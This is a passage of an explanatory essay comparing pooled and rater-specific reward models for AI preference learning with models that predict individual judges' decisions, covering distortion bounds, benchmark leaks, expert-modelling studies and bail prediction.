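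Zhang and colleagues tried that harder problem. The mean-and-spread version, trained in the original way, matched raters' choices only 53 percent of the time on MultiPref and 57 percent on HelpSteer2. They then changed the training to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to account for how similar the two answers were. Accuracy rose to 66 and 68 percent, about as accurate as ordinary reward models.

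On the test for detecting divisive pairs, where guessing scores 0.5, the new version scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the full distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models detect disagreement, but not reliably. Ties and strong preferences probably help because a choice alone gives little information about spread. A small gap with a narrow spread can predict the same choice as a large gap with a wide spread.

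### How much average value can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad pooled training can be for raters on average. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means the method could deliver as little as half the best achievable average value.

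They assume that each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula. In place of the gap between scores, it uses the gap between the two answers' values to that rater, multiplied by a number β that measures how consistently raters choose what they value more. They also assume unlimited comparisons from many raters. If each rater supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

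(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For a pooled reward model without a penalty for drifting from the system's earlier behaviour, distortion can't exceed the square of this number. The table gives both bounds.

| β | Chance of preferring an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
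| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large β, the pooled model's true worst case is at least about β, so more consistent raters make the problem worse. Inconsistency shows how strong a preference is, because a rater who slightly prefers one answer will sometimes choose the other, while a rater with a strong preference hardly ever will. When β is high, even fairly small differences in value produce nearly unanimous choices, and the comparisons no longer show how much people care.

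To see why some loss is unavoidable, let β be 5 and suppose 9 percent of raters value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 91 percent value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, so a wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The average value of a is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the others, but the pooled results don't distinguish it from them.

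A method called Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time, rather than scoring answers. Its distortion never exceeds the lower of the two bounds in the table, even with a limit on drift. But it doesn't give a better result every time. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning would always choose A, which is the better choice in the second set of values but delivers 0.55 instead of B's 0.95 in the first.

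When training limits how far the AI system can drift, the distortion of a pooled reward model can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and nearly all comparisons are against a popular answer c. Most raters value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one rater in 4,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of those few raters, so the reward model scores b above a. If the AI system almost never wrote c before training, the limit on drift leaves it to choose between a and b. It will move towards b, even though b's average value is about 1/400 of a's.

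That case shows what could happen, but it is a poor estimate of what usually happens. It depends on the difference between winning about 3.0 and 2.5 comparisons in 10,000, which a dataset the size of MultiPref couldn't detect. It also requires raters to compare answers that the system hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the system's usual output. The value of β for real raters is also uncertain, because estimating it would require separating each person's inconsistency from differences between people.

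The lower bound on every method's loss assumes one comparison per rater. If each rater supplies several, and the data record which comparisons came from the same person, a method could in principle infer from the same few people repeatedly choosing *a* that they value it highly. Neither a pooled reward model nor Nash learning uses this information, so the lower bound still applies to both.

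## Does modelling each rater separately work better?

A rater-specific reward model uses the record of who made each comparison, but like a judge-specific model, it has too little data, because most raters make few comparisons. Developers also usually want the model to work for people who contributed no comparisons to the training data.

### How can a model represent a rater?

The idea comes from text labelling, such as deciding whether a comment is hateful. In 2022, Aida Davani and colleagues trained a shared language model with a separate output for each annotator:

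r(x, i) = h_i(e(x))

Here x is the text, e(x) is the list of numbers that the shared model computes from it, and h_i is the output layer for annotator i. A new annotator has to label enough examples to train a new layer. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in the same year, instead uses an embedding for each annotator, much like a judge embedding, along with demographic facts. Developers choose the kinds of people on an imaginary jury, and the model predicts their verdicts.

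In a reward model, x is a prompt together with one answer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a description of the rater from the rater's past choices:

r(x, i) = R(e(x), z_i), where z_i = Q(D_i)

D_i is the set of comparisons that rater i has made, and Q is a neural network that turns them into a list of numbers, z_i. This list is a latent variable, meaning nobody observes it directly. Q produces the list for a new rater from a few comparisons, without further training.

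A simpler design scores every answer on a set of shared features and lets raters differ only in how much each feature counts:

r(x, i) = w_i · f(x)

With two features, this is w_i1 × f_1(x) + w_i2 × f_2(x). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) independently propose this design. The model learns the features from all the raters' comparisons together, without anyone naming them in advance, and then freezes them. A new rater's choices therefore have to determine only a short list of weights.

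The description of a rater can also be ordinary text. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to guess why a rater made each choice. They keep the guesses that help predict the same rater's other choices and condense them into a short persona. The persona and some of the past choices then go into the prompt of the model that judges new answers. The method usually needs 5 to 15 comparisons from a new rater. *FSPO* (2025) instead trains a language model to adapt to a few of a user's choices in its prompt. The researchers train it on synthetic preferences because they know of no large, high-quality, openly available dataset of real users.

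### Fitting a new rater from five choices

Suppose a model has two features, detail and plainness, and follows LoRe's rule that a rater's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. A rater's score for an answer is then w × detail + (1 − w) × plainness, where w is the rater's weight on detail.

A new rater compares five pairs. In each pair, one answer is 2 points higher on detail and 2 points lower on plainness, so the gap between their scores is

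2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2

The rater picks the more detailed answer four times out of five. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices best when it gives the detailed answer an 80 percent chance, which requires a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Solving 4w − 2 = 1.39 gives a weight of 0.85 on detail and 0.15 on plainness.

Suppose that in a new pair, the first answer is 1 point more detailed but 3 points less plain. The gap is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, so the model predicts a 60 percent chance that this rater prefers the first answer. If the rater had picked the detailed answer three times instead of four, the weight on detail would have been 0.60 and the prediction about 35 percent. That one choice reverses the prediction, and it could easily be luck, because a rater whose true weight is 0.60 has about a one-in-three chance of picking the detailed answer at least four times out of five.

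Partial pooling is the usual remedy. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each rater's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, and penalise large deviations. They also allow negative weights, so that one rater can dislike a feature that another likes. LoRe can't represent this disagreement with a single feature. On simulated raters with opposing tastes, LoRe got 51 percent of choices right with one feature, while the version with negative weights got 89 percent.

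### Simulated raters and real ones

Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters in their main experiment. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and made each rater either like or dislike each property. The model didn't receive these properties and had to learn its own features. After seeing ten choices from a rater who wasn't in the training data, it correctly predicted around 70 percent of that rater's other choices, averaged over 500 such raters. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance with the same ten choices in their prompts.

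Simulated raters like these can disagree far more than people probably do. If a rater is equally likely to like or dislike each property, every set of preferences is as common as its exact opposite. Raters then split evenly over every pair of answers, so no pooled model can be more than 50 percent accurate.

The table compares pooled and rater-specific models of human raters, with one simulated experiment for contrast. In every comparison, the rater-specific model was tested on raters whose choices it hadn't trained on, except for the few choices used to fit the model to each rater or to describe that rater.

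| Experiment | New raters | Choices from each | Pooled model | Rater-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, very diverse simulated raters | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training rater | 20 people | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training rater | 20 people | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
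| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 people | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM, latent variable | 378 people | usually 5–15 | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM, personas added to the pooled model | 378 people | usually 5–15 | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 60 people | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

In the simulated experiment, Bose and colleagues calculated each rater's preferences as a weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models. LoRe assumes that preferences have exactly this form, so its seven-point gain shows that the fitting works, but not that real people's preferences can be described this way.

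The Reddit result is more encouraging. Paid workers chose between two summaries of the same post, and LoRe predicted new workers' choices better than a pooled model did. But when Bose and colleagues gave both models 150 comparisons from each training rater instead of 100, LoRe's advantage fell from 6.2 points to 2.4, mostly because the pooled model improved. The experiment also had only 20 workers for training and 20 for testing, and 20 people is a small sample for learning how people in general differ. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the error for new people, and with a fixed number of raters that bound never shrinks to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes.

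Ryan and colleagues found that an ordinary pooled model beat the latent-variable model by six points on PRISM. The test was uneven because they trained the pooled model on every comparison not used for scoring, and the latent-variable model on a smaller, filtered set. Adding personas to the pooled model is a fairer test of whether knowing the rater helps, and the changes this produced were all within the margin of error.

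Personas and past choices did help Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that had no training on these comparisons. Its score rose from 54 to 57 percent on PRISM and from 57 to 62 percent on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The persona seems to have contributed little, since the past choices alone did at least as well. A pooled model built on the same language model scored much higher, with 64 and 71 percent.

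### A leak worth ten points

The table's largest gain for real people is ten points on PRISM, from only about four choices per rater. Eldagla and colleagues found a leak in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could get about 98 percent of comparisons right by recognising the brackets. With the formatting corrected, LoRe got about 59 percent right, no better than the existing reward model it builds on.

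Bose and colleagues published 71 percent rather than 98, but Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with Bose's team indicates the bug affected the published figures. The leak could have helped a pooled model too, so it isn't clear why LoRe gained so much more from it. Whatever the reason, the ten points are no longer evidence that rater-specific models work. Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun the Reddit experiment, so we don't know whether the bug affected it too.

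### Does the personal part of the model do anything?

Eldagla and colleagues separated the shared weights from the personal ones, so they could delete the personal weights and measure what they had contributed. They did this for 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from five countries, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result did not change when they looked only at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, or when they removed the penalty on personal deviations.

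They also predicted each person's choices with weights fitted to someone else, a swap test that the study of UK employment tribunals lacked. Accuracy stayed about the same on PRISM and Community Alignment. On simulated raters with built-in differences, using the wrong person's weights lowered accuracy by 40 points.

Fitting personal weights slightly reduced accuracy for new raters. With five choices per person, accuracy was 65.4 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for the shared weights alone. Even with 50 choices, personal weights were still less accurate than the shared weights alone. We would expect this if the personal weights were mostly fitting noise.

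To check that their method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that half the raters favoured a certain feature and half opposed it. With 15 comparisons per rater, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method would therefore have found a strong division of this kind in the original data if there had been one, but it might have missed a weaker one.

Eldagla and colleagues could also have missed real differences because their features came from the internal numbers of an existing reward model, which they kept frozen. If pooled training had left the things people disagree about out of those numbers, no choice of weights could recover them. The artificial preferences would still show up, because they were planted in those same numbers. Barreto and colleagues saw something like this with their simulated raters. Fitting personal weights to features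 from a pooled model gave no gain, but fitting them to features learned with the raters' identities did help.

### The same people two years later

A model of a rater is useful only if the rater's preferences last. In most of these experiments, researchers held out some of each person's comparisons for testing but did not specifically choose the latest ones, so a passing mood could be mistaken for a lasting preference.

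In a much harder test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One had been tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, a second had also learned an embedding for that person, a third had a description of the person in its prompt, and the fourth was an ordinary model.

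People preferred both tuned chatbots to the other two, but the personal embedding brought only a marginal gain over tuning on everyone's ratings. The experiment tested chatbots, not reward models, so it doesn't show how accurately a model could predict each person's choices. A chatbot may also fail to use what it has learned about someone. Still, this is the best evidence on whether personal tuning pleases the person it is meant for.

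Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four chatbots roughly as the real ones had, but they predicted individual judgments far less accurately than the real participants' own consistency would allow. This is a reason to distrust tests that use only simulated raters, and such tests are still common. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) tests a new rater-specific method on three benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated preferences.

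### When raters choose their own questions

PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each person wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), the answers came from models drawn at random from a set of 21. The prompts weren't randomised, though, because each rater wrote their own, as if judges could choose their own cases.

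Suppose everyone prefers the shorter answer 80 percent of the time on cooking questions and the longer answer 80 percent of the time on politics questions. Someone who asks about cooking nine times out of ten, and about politics otherwise, will choose the shorter answer 74 percent of the time. Someone with the reverse mix will choose it 26 percent of the time. The two seem to have opposite tastes, although they would choose the shorter answer equally often if they asked the same questions.

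A rater-specific model could learn that the first person likes short answers and the second likes long ones. It would beat a pooled model that hadn't learned how preferences depend on the topic, even on new conversations, as long as people kept returning to their favourite topics. Judges' surnames at the European Court of Human Rights worked similarly, because they indicated which country was accused.

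The confusion can also hide real differences, because a pooled model may already predict a rater's tastes from the prompt, as Kirk and colleagues note about the chatbot they tuned on everyone's ratings. So PRISM can make individual raters look more or less important than they are, and finding no personal effect in it doesn't prove that people agree.

Another problem is that after the opening turn, the conversation continues with the model whose answer the person rated highest, so their earlier choices influence which answers they see next. Ryan and colleagues also point out that a PRISM rater has probably expressed several preferences about the same topic, so 20 comparisons may cover only a few topics.

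The solution is to draw prompts from a common pool and assign them to raters at random, as courts do with cases. Having several people judge the same pair also helps, because researchers can then observe disagreement directly. MultiPref allows this, with raters drawn from a pool of 227, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many public datasets with diverse annotators, each annotator rates different answers. The Reddit workers at least compared summaries of posts they hadn't written, though Bose and colleagues don't say how the posts were assigned.

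### The newest benchmark

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is the most recent benchmark designed specifically for personalised reward models. (*UXBench Pro*, from October 2026, is newer, but it uses a personalised reward model to grade chatbots.) The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different person and each with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to satisfy the list and another meant not to. A reward model has to identify the answer meant to satisfy the list.

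The best score in any of the three subject areas was 76 percent, by Gemini 3 Flash itself. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models struggle with personal preferences, but the models in this test had no information about the person. The score is therefore closer to a base rate, which a model can reach by picking the answer most people would prefer. A rater-specific model would have to beat that score to show that it had learned anything about individuals.

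A difference in general quality probably explains the high score. Ma and colleagues intended the two answers to be equally good apart from the personal requirements, but human reviewers rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4. Giving the reward models the person's past questions usually made them less accurate. But when Ma and colleagues trained another model to turn those questions into a list of likely requirements, the reward models were often more accurate than they were without any personal information.

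The benchmark is a limited test of rater-specific models because the people never chose between the two answers. It measures agreement with a written list of requirements rather than with anyone's decisions. It also has only one question per person, so it can't show whether a model would predict the same person's next choice.

*PerSPL* (October 2026) follows better practice in comparing pooled and rater-specific models and reporting separate scores for raters in the training data and new raters. But one of its tests on real people, which uses Chatbot Arena data, has only 571 comparisons per run. With so few, chance alone could move a score by about four points, more than most of the gains researchers are trying to detect.

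### Do raters differ less than judges?

Including the judge's identity improved accuracy by about four percentage points in US asylum cases, beyond what the hearing location could explain, and macro-F1 by about three points in UK employment tribunals. Separate models for French judges scored three to six points higher in macro-F1 than the pooled model, though leakage may have caused some of that gain. Modelling real raters separately improved results by two to six points in the Reddit experiment, but hardly at all in the studies with cleaner comparisons.

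We can't conclude that raters are more alike than judges, because comparing two answers hides differences in strictness, one of the main ways people differ. Suppose a strict rater gives two answers 40 and 50 out of 100, and a generous rater gives them 80 and 90. Both prefer the second answer, so their comparisons look identical. If they were judges who scored two claims this way and granted any claim above 60, the strict one would refuse both and the generous one would grant both.

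Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, shows this with the scores that PRISM raters gave to individual answers. He fitted a personal scale and offset for each of 1,394 raters:

predicted score = α_i × r(x) + β_i

Here r(x) is the score from a pooled reward model, β_i measures how generous rater i is, and α_i measures how widely the rater spreads scores. Raj used partial pooling to estimate both. The root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. But accuracy at predicting which of two answers a rater preferred stayed at 68.3 percent, because β_i cancels when we subtract one answer's score from the other's, and a positive α_i never changes which answer scores higher.

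Much of what a judge's name contributes in asylum cases is this kind of overall severity. A rater-specific model of comparisons gets no credit for severity and can improve only by learning how people weigh the features of an answer. That takes more data, as it did with judges. Zambrano had at least 300 rulings for each judge he modelled separately, while most of the raters in these experiments made far fewer comparisons. (The people from Community Alignment come close, with a median of 225, so a shortage of data is a less convincing explanation there.)

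The scores also have different baselines. Denying every asylum claim would have been right 65 percent of the time. When raters compare two answers, either answer can come first, so neither position is favoured and guessing gets 50 percent. A three-point gain in macro-F1 also isn't equivalent to a three-point gain in accuracy. A fair comparison would need the same kind of task for raters and judges. Researchers could ask raters whether each answer is acceptable on its own, or ask judges which of two defendants deserves the longer sentence.

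## Is a model that predicts the judge as good as the judge?

An accuracy score counts every decision the judge made as the right answer. That suits a lawyer who only wants to know what the judge will do. It is a problem for anyone who uses the model in place of the judge, as developers do when they train an AI system on a reward model, because some of the judge's decisions may not deserve copying.

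Suppose the judges in a bail court release 80 percent of defendants who have missed a court date before, but one judge releases only half of them. This judge's departure from the average has at least three possible explanations:

- **Error.** The judge overestimates how often these defendants will miss court again. (Deciding similar cases differently from one day to the next would also count as error.)
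- **Values.** The judge estimates the risk correctly but minds a missed hearing more than the other judges do, compared with jailing someone who would have turned up.
- **Information.** The judge asks why each defendant missed the earlier date and detains those without a good answer. The court's database doesn't record the answers.

The database looks the same in all three cases. Half of the defendants with a missed court date were released, so a judge-specific model fitted to the data would predict a 50 percent chance of release. That model would be equally accurate and equally well calibrated whichever explanation was true, so we can't use its score to decide whether to copy the judge. If the cause is error, we shouldn't. If it is a difference of values, the answer depends on who is entitled to decide how bad a missed hearing is. If it is information, this may be the best judge in the courthouse,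 but the model can't imitate the judge's skill because the database doesn't record which defendants gave good answers.

Data on what happened after each decision might help, though more decisions of the same kind wouldn't. Suppose 20 in every 100 of these defendants would miss court if released. A judge who released 50 without extra information about their risk would see about 10 of them miss court, or 20 percent. A judge whose questions identified 18 of the 20, and who detained those 18, would see at most two of the 50 miss court, or 4 percent. Outcomes can therefore show that a judge has useful information, but not whether a decision came from misjudging the risk or from the judge's values. To separate those, someone would have to ask the judge how risky each defendant seemed.

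### Models that beat the experts they copy

Inconsistency is the easiest kind of error to remove, because a simple model always gives the same answer to the same input. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested whether this consistency is enough to make a model of an expert better than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings.

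Goldberg fitted these models without using the patients' diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. When he fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 21 of the 29 still did better.

The gain was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, rose from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their models. Goldberg explains it with a formula:

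psychologist's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

model's accuracy = G × R_e

R_e measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis (0.46 here). G measures how closely the psychologist's weighted sum agrees with that best one (0.68). R_s measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow their own weighted sum (0.77). C captures anything the psychologist gets right that a weighted sum can't express, such as an informative combination of scores (0.08).

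The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The first term of the psychologists' formula is only 0.24 because they did not always follow their own weights. Their insight into combinations of scores adds less than 0.05.

C could be much larger for a judge who relied on facts missing from the database. Goldberg's psychologists had the same 11 scores as the models, so they had no such extra information. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had apparently already removed most of the inconsistency in the ratings.

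Nine years later, Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* cast doubt on the idea that such a model keeps the expert's wisdom and discards the lapses. It compared models of experts with models whose weights were random except for the direction of each factor, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

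| Task | Experts | Models of the experts | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial task with drawn shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

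Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, and equal weights beat both every time. So the accuracy of the models of experts depended little on how each expert weighted the factors. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which factors matter and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them.

Dawes knew of only one published study in which people predicted better than models of their own judgments. In that study, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the models. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios and refitted the models, and 72 percent of the new models were more accurate than the loan officers they were based on. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80 percent right.

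A model of expert judgment doesn't correct mistakes that the experts make every time. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes an experiment in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. They largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but its predictions had little to do with the actual yield. The model showed that the experts put too much weight on ear length. A pooled model of these experts would have scored well on tests of judgment prediction, even though it would have been nearly useless for choosing corn.

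### Bail decisions in New York

Bail is a harder test for models, since judges see defendants in person and may notice things that no database records. Under New York law, judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used about 555,000 decisions from 2008 to 2013 and set aside another 203,000 for a final test. They trained one model to predict whether a defendant would miss court and another to predict whether the judge would release them. Both models used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

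Judges released 74 percent of the defendants, and nobody knows what the others would have done if released. A judge may have detained a man with a clean record because the man said he was leaving the state. A model trained only on released defendants would rate him as low risk, and because he was detained, no outcome could show that the rating was wrong.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases went to whichever judge was working that day, so judges in the same courthouse and period saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 percent of defendants. The team used each model to choose which of these released defendants to detain, since their later behaviour was on record. They could then compare the results with those of stricter judges, who had detained more people from a similar group.

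The table shows the comparison for the second most lenient fifth of judges, whose detention rate was 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth.

| Who picks the extra people to detain | Fall in missed court dates from detaining 6.6 points more | Extra detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model that predicts judges | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
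| Model that predicts defendants | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model that predicted the judges' decisions had no data on who missed court, yet it made better decisions than the judges. Whatever made the judges depart from its predictions, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's mood, made their decisions worse on average. But copying the judges achieved only half of the possible reduction in detention and a third of the possible extra reduction in missed court dates. The model had also copied the judges' consistent mistakes, so the rest of the improvement came from predicting the defendants' behaviour directly.

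The model of the judges might have won only because it averaged many people, as the 29 psychologists' combined rating did. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate model to each judge with at least 5,000 cases. These judge-specific models outperformed the actual judges too. (All the models chose only among people whom the most lenient judges had already released, so they benefited from anything those judges had noticed.)

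An average can also hide judges who use private information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10 percent did better. A model that removed every departure from the average would discard the good overrides along with the bad.

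Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that using the model of defendants' behaviour to rank everyone for release would have cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent with no more detention, or detention by 41.8 percent with no more missed dates. These figures depend on a guess about how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. But even if everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court, 58 percent of the reduction in missed dates and 44 percent of the reduction in detention would remain.

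These gains could still be an illusion if judges were pursuing other goals, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked several. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have cut rearrests by 11 percent, and the model could have jailed the same numbers of Black and Hispanic people as the judges did while keeping almost all of its gains. The researchers' data did not cover defendants' jobs or families, which some judges may consider regardless of what the law says.

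As indirect evidence, they cite an experiment in Philadelphia in which judges who received statistical guidelines moved their decisions closer to the guidelines. They argue that judges who were already achieving their own goals would have ignored them. This is weak evidence, since judges may follow official guidelines out of deference.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence may think the crime deserves it. Bail in New York suits the model unusually well because the law already specifies much of what judges should value.

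### Should a judge care what the model predicts?

Most rulings have no later event that could prove them right or wrong. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) argues that in such cases a prediction alone gives a judge no useful information, and only legal justifications should matter. Its argument doesn't cover tools that estimate a defendant's risk, so the bail study doesn't refute it.

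Bex and Prakken argue that a judge can't infer from a model's 80 percent accuracy on test cases that most colleagues would probably decide the present case as the model predicts. Their reason is that the judge knows far more about the case than the model's prediction. They give the example of an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. A ball drawn at random has an 80 percent chance of being red, but not if you take it from the top and know that someone put the blue balls in last. Similarly, a model may be right about all the clear cases and often wrong about the hard ones. The judge has to study the case to find out which kind it is, and Bex and Prakken say that the judge can then ignore the prediction.

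The last step of that argument is too strong. Suppose the model is right in every clear case and in half of the hard ones. A judge who is certain that a case is hard learns nothing from the prediction. But a judge who thinks the case is equally likely to be clear or hard should give the prediction a 75 percent chance of matching what colleagues would decide. A surprising prediction could also prompt the judge to check for a missed precedent. Knowing more about a case doesn't guarantee a better decision, as New York's bail judges showed.

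Bex and Prakken have a better argument about what counts as success. A doctor and an algorithm that look for skin cancer do the same task, and examining the cells under a microscope shows which was right. A court model does a different task from the judge, because it only predicts the decision that the judge has to make. A model that predicts a legally wrong decision still counts as accurate if the judge makes that decision. If every judge had to follow the model, its accuracy would rise to 100 percent however bad its predictions were. Bex and Prakken would let judges consult a model only if it gives legal reasons, and judges would then use it much as they use textbooks or colleagues' advice.

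Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object to treating a judge as a mechanism that turns briefs into rulings. They mainly criticize a study of the European Court of Human Rights by Aletras and colleagues, who suggested that the Court could use a predictive model like theirs to prioritize likely violations. The model's most predictive group of words in cases about private and family life included "son" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell point out that a court using the model to order its cases might put sons ahead of daughters, or Russians ahead of Poles. People can question and rebuke a judge who does that.

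They also compare the model's accuracy to the chance correlation between margarine consumption and divorces in Maine. This is unfair because Aletras and colleagues tested their model on cases it hadn't trained on, where a coincidence would rarely help. But the word "russian" could reliably predict past outcomes and still be a bad reason to hear a case sooner, no matter how accurate the model is.

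Modern language models can write legal reasons for their predictions, which seems to meet part of the demand. But in a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner said it isn't clear whether a model's decisions are actually based on those reasons. Legal realists have long raised the same doubt about judges. Even insincere reasons are useful, because they give the losing side something to appeal against.

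An accurate model could also spread a court's bias. If judges wrongly reject a kind of valid claim, the model will correctly predict that such claims fail. Pasquale and Cashwell worry that lawyers who rely on the model will stop bringing these claims, leaving the court fewer chances to correct itself. They accept that the same model could help researchers expose the bias.

### Language models compared with human judges

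In Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant affected the rulings of the 31 US federal judges but not those of GPT-4o. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), reports that GPT-4o's answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but still treated them as legally irrelevant.

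In his lecture, Posner described another experiment, in which judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some factual and legal mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Here the judges' departures from the rules look like plain errors.

The war-crimes case is less clear. Law students decided it much as GPT-4o did, and Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He and Saran suggest that experienced judges depart from the rules because they recognise when following them would be unjust. The experiment can't show whether this is right, because a judge moved by sympathy would vote the same way whether he was exercising mercy or being swayed by an irrelevant fact.

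*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), an Israeli study, compared the sentences chosen by 123 retired judges with those chosen by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, the study treats that average as a minimal standard and suggests that models which meet it may be more accurate than judges.

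A model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence without being closer to the right one. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and a model always gives 9. The judges' sentences differ from their mean of 8 years by 2.4 years on average, and the model's differs by one. If the right sentence is 12 years, the judges miss it by four years on average and the model by three. If the right sentence is 4 years, the judges again miss by four years on average, but the model misses by five. Being close to the average helps only if the average is roughly right, or if the model departs from it in the direction of the right sentence.

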